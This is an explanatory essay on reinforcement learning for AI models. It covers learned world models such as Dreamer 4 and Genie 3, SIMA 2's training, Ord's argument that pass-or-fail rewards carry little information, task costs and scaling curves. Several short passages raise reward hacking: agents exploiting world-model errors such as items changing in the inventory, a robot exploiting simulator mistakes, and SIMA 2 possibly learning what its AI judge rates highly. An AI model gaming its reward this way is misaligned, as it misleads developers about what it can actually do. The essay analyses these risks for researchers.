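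Dreamer 4's model also sometimes changes items in the player's inventory into other items by mistake. If stone occasionally turned into iron when the inventory was open, an agent might learn to keep opening it. The model's context also covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so if an agent put ore in a furnace and walked away for half a minute, the furnace could be different or missing when it came back.

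To limit the damage, Hafner and colleagues start each imagined game from a real situation and penalise the agent for straying too far from how people play. They also train the prediction part on ordinary clips, because training it on selected successes would make it overestimate what an action achieves. The penalty keeps the agent away from situations that the world model predicts poorly, but it may also keep the agent from finding better strategies that no player has tried.

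Learned simulators are also slow. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to cover Dreamer 4, lists slowness as Dreamer 4's disadvantage against earlier versions. Dreamer 4 produces about 21 frames per second on one high-end Nvidia chip, barely faster than the game itself. At that speed, with one game per chip, 64 attempts at a ten-minute task would take about 10 chip-hours, close to the number of robot-hours needed for 64 ten-minute attempts on real robots. But renting 64 chips is much easier than building 64 robots, and Dreamer 4 saves time by practising in short stretches instead of whole games.

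Hafner and colleagues also trained a version of the world model on robot video. People could use it to steer an imagined robot that picked up objects and turned over a bowl, with realistic results. This shows that the model's predictions respond sensibly to a person's commands. It is harder to know whether a robot could learn from those predictions, because a robot in training could find and exploit the model's mistakes, which a person steering it isn't trying to do.

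### SIMA 2 and Genie 3

Dreamer 4 learned one game, whereas Genie 3, another DeepMind system, turns a written description into a new world that a user can move around in. *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, presents the system as a source of unlimited worlds for training agents. The system produces 24 frames per second and keeps a world consistent for minutes.

Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that agents in these worlds have a limited range of actions and that the system struggles to model several agents interacting. Hafner and colleagues describe the controls as camera movement plus one general "interact" button. An agent could practise finding its way through a city, but not folding a shirt. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* adds that a session lasts only a few minutes and that the system can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

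SIMA 2 has trained in these worlds. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks that looked achievable, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on these scored attempts. It practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the researchers tested it in natural scenes, with tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural scenes.

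This is evidence of transfer within generated worlds, but it is weaker than it looks. Most tasks were about navigation, and the urban and natural worlds came from the same generator. Gemini also scored both the practice and the test, so SIMA 2 could have learned behavior that Gemini rates highly. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

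SIMA 2's results in unfamiliar games are more informative because a program checked them. In Minecraft, which it was not trained on, SIMA 2 managed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor managed only two types of task. But most of SIMA 2's training data was human play, and it started from a much more capable language model, so RL can't account for all of the improvement.

### Hand-coded and learned simulators compared

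| | Hand-coded simulator | Learned world model | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | a developer can change one rule and replay the same start | a prompt or image sets the scene, but the rules come from the training data | people reset the scene, never quite identically |
| Checking success | a program can read the exact state | a person or another model judges the video | a person or a model judges, but the outcome is real |
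| Breadth | what developers have written | what the videos cover | unlimited |
| Typical error | physics that nobody included | objects that change or disappear | none in the physics, though sensors and judges can be wrong |

Zhang and colleagues favour hand-coded environments because developers can control and check them. Developers can test the rules like any other program and find out exactly which change made an agent fail. This requires access to the code. SIMA 2's developers had no access to the internal state of commercial games, so they wrote programs that detected messages on the screen. That method might fail in Genie 3, which often produces legible text only if the world description included it.

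Hand-coded and learned simulators can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues suggest fixing the rules in code and letting a language model fill in the content, such as the pages of a website. Hand-coded simulators can generate training data for world models, with every action recorded. Neither method adds physics that is missing from both the code and the videos.

*Physical AI* recommends using world models to compare candidate controllers, predict risks and supplement real data, but not to replace measurements on a robot. A developer might train 100 controllers in a world model, discard those that fail, and test only the best five on the robot. This saves money only if controllers that do well in the model also tend to do well on the robot. To check that, the developer would also have to test some of the rejected controllers on the robot.

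## What one sample of reinforcement learning costs

The third premise is that developers can gather enough experience. The scarce resource is machine time for robots and computing for language models, which may use a lot of it on a rollout that yields only a pass or fail. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates how little information that is by comparing the most a model could learn per token in pretraining with the most it could learn per token in RL.

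He measures information in bits. An event to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10.

### Bits per token

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so an untrained model would get about 16 bits of information from seeing the next token. That falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. The next token becomes fairly predictable when the model can also use the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

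As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage by its training data. With about 10¹² parameters at about 30 bits each, and about 10¹³ training tokens, the model has about 3 bits of storage per token. This makes his figure possible but doesn't confirm it. Models also still work well when developers round each parameter to 8 bits.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole rollout yields at most 1 bit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem and its successor about 23,000, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical rollout for reasoning models of that period. For agents he uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. Ord guesses that about 1 million of these were tokens the model wrote. The two ratios are:

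- reasoning: 3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000
- long agent tasks: 3 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 3,000,000

Ord states the range as 1,000 to 1,000,000, rounding the top figure to an order of magnitude. He doesn't derive the bottom figure, but shorter rollouts produce it. The average rollout of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by RL directly on a base model, grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, which gives ratios of 1,500 to 27,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, also arrives at about 1,000, for rollouts of some thousands of tokens. The width of Ord's range therefore comes mostly from the length of the task, with school mathematics at the bottom and day-long software projects at the top.

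Counting by token also understates the difference in chip time. In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens of a text at once because the text already exists. A model generating a rollout has to write each token before starting the next, which uses the chip less efficiently.

A full run of reinforcement learning gives a model little information. By Thinking Machines' count, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. At 1 bit per rollout, that is less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, a model in pretraining would receive as much information from 1.8 million tokens, roughly the length of fifteen novels.

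### Bits per rollout

A rollout gives a full bit only if the model passes half the time. If it nearly always fails, another failure is no surprise. For a pass rate p, the average information is the entropy of the result:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Pass rate | Average bits per rollout | Tokens per bit, with 10,000-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
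| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 880,000 |

The information per unit of computing is the number of rollouts per unit times the average bits per rollout. At a pass rate of 1%, Ord's ratio of 30,000 rises to about 370,000. At that rate, a success provides 6.6 bits and a failure 0.014, so the 1% of rollouts that succeed provide about four fifths of the information on average.

An untrained network would hardly ever succeed. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of completing even "The sky is" correctly, if only one of 100,000 tokens is right, whereas pretraining supplies that token on the first attempt.

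How much this matters in practice depends on how long training stays at low pass rates. Two assumptions give different answers, and neither has good support for RL on language models. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, going from 0.001% to 0.01% takes as much as going from 1% to 10%, and training spends most of its time at low pass rates. But the measured regularities behind this idea concern errors. If each tenfold fall in the error rate takes the same amount of computing, going from 90% to 99% takes as much as going from 0% to 90%, and training spends far longer at high pass rates, where results are also predictable.

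Developers can also avoid most of the loss by choosing suitable tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted pass rates between about 3% and 70%. In that range, a rollout carries between 0.19 bits and 1 bit, with the maximum at a 50% pass rate. The number of rollouts needed per bit therefore varies by a factor of about five, much less than Ord's factor of 30,000.

They have to choose task by task, however, because the same average pass rate can yield different amounts of information. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters earned no reward in 83% of its rollouts on simple Python problems. Each rollout would give 0.66 bits if the model had a 17% chance of passing each problem, but none if it always solved 17% of the problems and never solved the others.

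### Can pass or fail tell a model more than the answer?

The information in one particular outcome isn't comparable to an average over outcomes, and comparing the two can make RL seem to beat pretraining once the model is good. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, seeing that token carries 0.15 bits. The entropy of a 90% pass rate is 0.47 bits, but that is an average over passing and failing.

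Suppose a text begins "Bob's favourite colour is", and the model gives blue 50%, red 30% and green 20%. Reading the next word gives it 1.49 bits on average. In RL, the model would guess a colour using the same probabilities and learn only whether the guess was right. Guessing blue would give it 1 bit on average, red 0.88 and green 0.72. Weighted by how often it makes each guess, the average is 0.91 bits. Knowing the right colour also tells the model whether its guess was right, so the full answer can never be less informative. When there are only two possible answers, the two signals are equally informative.

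The rewards for a group of rollouts also carry limited information. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem that has one correct answer, and its final answers are 42 three times, 17 twice, 9 twice and 3 once. The rewards can follow only five patterns, since either one of those four answers is right or none is. The group therefore gives at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. In general, K rollouts on such a problem give at most log₂(K + 1) bits. This maximum is 3.2 bits for 8 rollouts and 6.0 for 64, so it less than doubles with eight times as many rollouts.

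The limit applies only where a single answer is correct. Many different programs can pass the same unit tests, so eight attempts to fix a bug could pass or fail in any combination, and the maximum is again 1 bit per rollout. Extra rollouts also make the update less noisy, so they can be worth running even on mathematics problems.

### The price of a task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put the cost in dollars. They start from the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for its model Grok 4, since xAI could have sold the computing that it used for training. By their account, rollouts on SWE-bench Verified run to about 20,000 tokens, and those on the newest training tasks to about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that such transcripts were growing fivefold a year, so they assume 500,000. With 64 rollouts the cost of using a task in one training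 run is

500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480.

They assume that a laboratory uses each task five times, in research and in production, which makes $2,400.

The result is sensitive to each assumption:

| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts | Price per million tokens | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64 | $15 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | 64 | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $15 | $120 | $600 |
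| 500,000 | 64 | $5 | $160 | $800 |

Erdil and colleagues take the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but Thinking Machines counts 16 rollouts per question for R1-Zero. The last row adjusts for the profit in xAI's price, since a company's own computing could easily cost a third of what it charges customers. Laboratories also train on many shorter tasks. A lower estimate for hard programming tasks is $0.10 to $1 per rollout, with 100 to 1,000 rollouts over a task's life, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. With the 320 rollouts that Mechanize assumes, a task would cost $32 to $320 instead of $2,400.

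Mechanize, which sells RL environments, uses its figure to argue that laboratories should pay more for tasks. If each task uses $2,400 of computing, a laboratory that pays only $100 for the task risks wasting that computing on a poor one. In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would spend a few thousand dollars per task for their main models, and would rely more on full-time experts than on generated tasks or cheap contractors. Bad tasks do waste computing, but it doesn't follow that laboratories should spend as much on tasks as on computing. A laboratory can order more chips much faster than it can find and manage people who write good tasks, so spending on environments may stay nearer a tenth of spending on RL computing.

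Market prices fall between the two positions. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. They had rarely seen $20,000, and only for unusually complex programming tasks. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a task that costs $1,000 when sold to several laboratories could cost nearly $5,000 when sold to only one.

Copies of websites are a separate expense. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts them at about $20,000 each and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds for its ChatGPT agent, which would come to several million dollars. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a product as complex as the workplace messaging program Slack costs about $300,000. If each copy is used for 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500.

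A laboratory that bought 100,000 tasks at $2,000 each and spent $2,400 per task on computing would pay $440 million. The largest companies could afford that. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Ten million tasks at the same prices would cost $44 billion, which even the largest companies could not afford. The third premise therefore depends on how many different tasks a model must train on before it can handle tasks that nobody has built.

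The cost also depends on the length of each rollout. If rollouts grew another 25-fold, to 12.5 million tokens, and token prices stayed the same, 64 rollouts of one task would cost $12,000. Tasks that take more days also delay learning, because a model can't learn from a month-long project until the month is over, however many copies work in parallel.

### Ceilings and amounts learned

Ord's figures are limits on what a model could learn, and he warns that it may learn much less. A higher limit for pretraining does not guarantee that the model learns more there.

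In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained only 13 new parameters, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). RL on school-level word problems raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, or to 95% with 120 new parameters. Training on written solutions instead raised it to only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

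The RL run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four rollouts per problem each time. The 90,000 rollouts provided at most 90,000 bits. Those 13 numbers can hold at most 208 bits, so even RL's low maximum was more than 400 times what this improvement required.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew the mathematics and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and models from Meta's Llama family needed about ten times as many trainable numbers for the same result. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Within these limits, the experiment shows that a few bits can make a large difference when a model can almost do the task already.

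Thinking Machines found something similar with LoRA, a common method that leaves the model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. In RL on mathematics, the smallest possible addition did as well as training the whole model. When models learned from large collections of written answers, small additions ran out of capacity and learning slowed. This fits Ord's claim that RL delivers little information per token. But that claim doesn't settle how useful RL is, because even the smallest addition could hold enough to match full training.

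RL can also learn much less than its ceiling allows. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) presents 1,877 artificial tasks about diagnosing faults in AI training runs, with partial credit for partly correct diagnoses. Training on 1,200 worked examples raised a model's score on the harder tasks to 0.785. Fifteen steps of GRPO without those examples raised it only from 0.311 to 0.314.

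They then applied 60 steps of GRPO to the model already trained on the examples. It gained 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of task, too little to distinguish from chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar kinds, which was just detectable. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every rollout. When all eight rollouts in a group make the same mistake, they get equal scores, so GRPO had little to compare. These were short runs, and longer ones might have done better. But where good examples are easy to write, a model may learn much more from them than from the same effort spent on rewards.

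### Getting more than one bit

The 1-bit limit comes from the pass-or-fail reward, which a developer can replace. If the reward is the number of tests a repaired program passes out of ten, it has eleven possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few.

Partial credit helped in at least one careful comparison. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. One reward counted only exact answers, and two others also gave credit for answers that shared words with the correct one. The exact-answer reward produced the worst agent in all three repetitions, even when the test counted only exact answers. This is probably because partial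 credit separates rollouts that would otherwise all score zero, but the experiment did not establish this.

An environment often returns more than a score. When a program crashes, the error message may identify the line and the missing variable. Ordinary GRPO lets the model read this message during the rollout but doesn't train it to use what the message shows about the earlier mistake. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a method that trains on this information. The model attempts a task and gets feedback. With the feedback added to its prompt, the same model then recomputes the probability of each token in the attempt. Training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones, so every token gets its own correction. The method beat strong RL baselines on science questions, tool use and competitive programming, and needed fewer samples.

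Other methods get the correction from a better-informed teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy of the model is given a verified solution and grades each token written by a copy without it, which uses 4 to 8 times fewer tokens than methods such as GRPO. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses a separate, stronger model as the grader. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a student model reached 70% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 hours of chip time, compared with 17,920 for RL. But these methods require existing solutions or a stronger model, so they are better at transferring an ability than at creating one.

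These savings are also relevant to Ord's ratio. Grading every token should deliver thousands of times as many bits as a single score at the end. If all bits were equally useful, the cost would have fallen by a similar factor, but it fell by only a factor of 4 to 10, so most of the extra bits must have been worth little.

The same seems true of long agent tasks. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), token-by-token grading by a copy of the model with privileged hints could not replace scores for individual steps. Success in code repair depends on a few decisions, such as which file to edit and when to stop, so grading every token spread the training over many that hardly mattered. A few scores on the important decisions can therefore be more useful than thousands of bits spread evenly across all tokens.

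AlphaZero, the main precedent for RL without human data, learned from more than the result of each chess game, which provides barely more than 1 bit. It searched ahead before each move, and training taught its network to predict the moves that the search favoured as well as the winner, so the network received a detailed target for every position. Search could provide these targets because the rules of chess are known exactly and take little compute to simulate, which isn't true of a kitchen or a company's accounts.

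### The right few bits

The fullest reply to Ord is that his count is correct but less important than he claims, because RL on language models works far better than the count suggests. A model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Sometimes it improves noticeably in ten, whereas ten updates of pretraining have almost no effect.

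The proposed explanation is that the two methods use their bits for different objectives. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, including Bob's favourite colour and the exact wording of a hurried comment, so the model learns to complete tasks only as a by-product. For any given task, nearly everything pretraining teaches is noise, and the few relevant bits are hard to pick out. RL measures success at the task directly, so although it delivers very few bits, all of them concern the task.

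Morris and colleagues explain their result similarly. A written solution mixes useful steps with arbitrary choices of phrase without marking which are which, so the model has to store both. In RL, only the features of a rollout that affect success correlate with the reward, so over many rollouts their effects add up and the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

Training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts usually improves it less than RL does, even though imitation gives a signal at every token. Supporters of the reply cite this as evidence, but it shows only that imitation adds little when a model imitates its own output, not that a few bits about the right objective help more than many bits about the wrong one. The model generated the tokens itself, so the only new information is which rollouts succeeded, which is still at most 1 bit for each. Imitating the successes also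 discards the failures, which RL uses.

People who make this reply concede that RL still receives very few bits, so it can teach only skills close to those the model already has, and can't teach a language from nothing. This also explains why RL is so much faster with language models than it was with Atari games. The Atari agents had to learn to see, move and play from their scores alone, while a language model needs only an adjustment. As tasks get harder, developers increasingly add a stage between pretraining and RL, called mid-training, in which the model is trained on examples of the kind of work it will later practise.

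This concession does not weaken the moderate version of the claim, in which RL builds on pretraining, but it is a serious problem for the radical version. At 1 bit per 10,000-token rollout, matching the 3 × 10¹³ bits that Ord attributes to GPT-4's pretraining would take 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens, or 30,000 times GPT-4's training data. A system that learns without human text would not need most of those bits, because they encode text it has no use for, such as old comment threads. But it would need a much richer signal than pass or fail. It could get one, for instance, by predicting the results of its actions, as Dreamer 4's world model does with video frames.

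### Deep but narrow gains

If RL provides so little information, its success needs explaining. Ord's best guess is that it teaches a few things very well. His examples are DeepMind's Atari and Go agents, whose skill didn't transfer to other games. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that its developers never had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so a better score in one area used to suggest improvement in many others.

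Ord predicts that this will become less true as developers rely more on RL. He expects models to keep improving at whatever laboratories choose to train, but to surprise their makers with untrained abilities less often. He also argues, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that RL training compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times more compute at inference, but his prediction about breadth doesn't depend on that estimate.

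The experiments with a single training environment support him. The models that Xi and colleagues trained improved far more in the environment they were trained in than elsewhere. Training in many environments worked better. Scores on outside tests roughly doubled in *Agent-World* and rose by 5.5 points for the larger model that Zarov and colleagues trained. The small search agent from the partial-credit experiment improved across seven sets of questions after training on one, though all seven involved looking things up. These gains are broader than those of an Atari agent, but they are mostly gains in tool use by models trained to use tools, and are far narrower than the range of abilities that came with GPT-3.

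So far Ord's prediction looks roughly right, but low information may not be the reason. A general habit, such as checking an answer before giving it, takes few bits to learn and helps with many tasks. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder mathematics, 196 numbers captured 87% of the average gain from full training across six tests. A model can also receive plenty of information and learn something narrow. Lv and colleagues' supervised model got a signal at every token but still relied on memorised tool names.

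The variety of training tasks seems to matter more than the amount of information in each reward for how broadly a model learns. AdA did better on new tasks after training on a larger pool of tasks, although the reward gave no more information about each one. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train one model with pass-or-fail rewards and another with detailed feedback on the same tasks, then repeat the comparison with ten times as many kinds of task. If Ord is right about the cause, detailed feedback should broaden what the models learn even when the tasks stay the same.

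If a model's breadth comes from the variety of its training data, developers have to pay for breadth in RL. In pretraining, text on subjects like Ming dynasty politics came with the rest of the internet at no extra cost. In RL, someone has to build each new kind of task, at $200 to $2,000 apiece, so laboratories will pay first for the skills their customers want.

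## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

A laboratory will pay high prices for training tasks if they make its models much better. So the third premise, that the experience is affordable, depends on how fast performance rises as developers use more compute for RL. The fifth, that no further breakthrough is required, depends on what kind of improvement RL produces. If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, it may run out of things to improve.

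### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. One showed the score rising with the compute used for RL. The other showed it rising with the compute used for inference, which is the process of answering a question and takes more compute as the model's reasoning gets longer. Ord compares the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic and cover roughly a hundredfold increase. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute a hundredfold raised it from about 33% to 66%.

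The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. RL needs four (10,000 times the compute) where inference needs two (100 times). With the exact RL slope of 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. In a later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. At that slope, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times the compute.

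Ord finds a similar relationship between RL training and output length when comparing finished models. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, and o1 could match it by writing about three times as many tokens. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on programming and science tests. That would be consistent with GPT-5 having had ten times as much RL training as o3, but OpenAI has not said how much it had.

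To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Three tenfold increases in inference compute correspond to six in RL compute, so an improvement of that size would take a million times more RL compute.

Poor returns on RL mattered little while it was a tiny part of the cost of training. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, a factor of 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point. In October 2025, Ord concluded that laboratories might get one more cheap tenfold increase and would then have to rely mainly on inference, which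 costs money every time someone uses the model.

### Epoch AI's reply

The main reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often better value than more RL for tasks that a model can already do. But it takes the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord read it off a few points on charts without numbers. The gain from more RL compute also depends on the training method. In one published comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was cheap, so later models may have got more from each unit of compute.

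Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models that learn from larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

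Falling prices are a good reason not to worry that users will keep paying for long chains of reasoning. Ord's point about training still needs an answer, because a company that can reach today's level of performance cheaply still has to pay for the next improvement.

### Why a constant handicap doesn't flatten the curve

Ord connects the shallow slope to the small amount of information that each rollout provides. But low information alone cannot explain a shallow slope. Suppose a score rises with pretraining compute C as a + b log₁₀ C, and suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same progress. The score from RL is then

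a + b log₁₀(C/10,000) = a − 4b + b log₁₀ C.

This line is 4b lower but rises just as steeply. It would flatten only if the inefficiency got worse as training went on.

Longer rollouts could have this effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If progress follows the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute produces half as much progress as it would if rollouts stayed the same length. This would explain part of Ord's gap, in which RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining.

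Overfitting may explain more of it. While RL was cheap, laboratories could add compute more easily than good new tasks, and repeated training on the same tasks improves results on a test of different tasks less and less. Developers can fix that by buying more tasks, which becomes the better use of money as compute costs rise. They can also limit the length of rollouts, but not by much if they want models to learn to do long projects.

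### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They describe its pass rate R after an amount of compute C by

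R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start of training, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. The final recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. At that value, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times. Most of the gain therefore comes during the ninefold increase from a third of C_mid to three times C_mid, and training beyond that adds very little.

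Their largest run took 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely. A developer can therefore test several methods in short runs and pay for a long run of only the most promising one.

Several choices raised the ceiling. The program that generates rollouts and the program that updates the model had been calculating slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's update rule also raised it considerably. Larger batches and longer rollouts did the same but slowed progress at first, so a developer who compared methods after a short run, without fitting a curve, would have chosen the wrong ones. Other choices mainly affected speed. For instance,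 generating new rollouts while the model was still updating on old ones left the ceiling about the same but let the model reach it much sooner.

This division became less clear when Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe. Most versions, including those with less precise arithmetic or DAPO's update rule, reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The precise arithmetic helped again when they trained a larger model. A measured ceiling can therefore reflect a fault in the method that some other change would also fix.

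The formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training tasks. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's best result using a sixth of the RL compute. The curves come from continued training on the same mathematics problems, so they don't test the claim about open-ended domains, which is that developers should keep adding new kinds of task.

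### Forecasting beyond the training subject

Over a short range, the curve from Khatri and colleagues looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports roughly straight lines for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, tested on problems similar to the training ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same for the company's own model. A straight line has no ceiling, so which description is right matters a great deal to anyone planning a run a thousand times larger.

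Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and a saturating curve to the first 200 steps of training, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then trained for another 150 steps. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the saturating curve predicted. Both forecasts worked well for mathematics tests but were less reliable for programming and planning. We therefore can't tell from the straight lines in OpenAI's charts how near a ceiling was, and a forecast that works in one subject may fail in another.

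### How pretraining changes the returns

The returns to RL also depend on the pretraining that came before it, whereas Ord's comparison treats RL as a substitute for pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using small models (5 million to 1 billion parameters) that read and write only chess moves. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then imitated worked examples that explored several continuations before choosing one, and finally trained with GRPO on puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

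Models that were better at predicting human moves solved more puzzles after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL, and the slope rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern after training on mathematical text. More pretraining therefore increases the gains from RL, so a slope measured on one base model, such as the slope Ord took from OpenAI's charts, may not hold for a better model.

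The best split of compute between pretraining and RL depended on the total budget. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL was 5% at the smallest budget and 32% at the largest. RL achieved little on a weak model, so a small budget was better used on pretraining. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and it was better to give RL a larger share. This fits the moderate version of the claim, though the models were tiny and a chess puzzle has a single correct solution.

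### Pass@k

A higher score doesn't reveal whether a model has learned something new or now does more often what it could already do. To find out, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after RL. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the pass rate is p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2% pass rate has a 0.98⁶⁴ = 27% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row, so it has a 73% chance of at least one success.

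Training can raise pass@1 (the ordinary pass rate) and lower pass@64 at the same time. On a test with two problems, for example, RL could make the model much better at the first but eliminate a rare approach it needed for the second.

| | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Second problem | 2% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
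| Average | 16% | 45% | 86% | 50% |

A user who wants one answer would prefer the trained model, but the untrained model would be better for a user who can make 64 attempts and reliably recognise the right answer.

### The case that RL only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the average pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems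 solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL does not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

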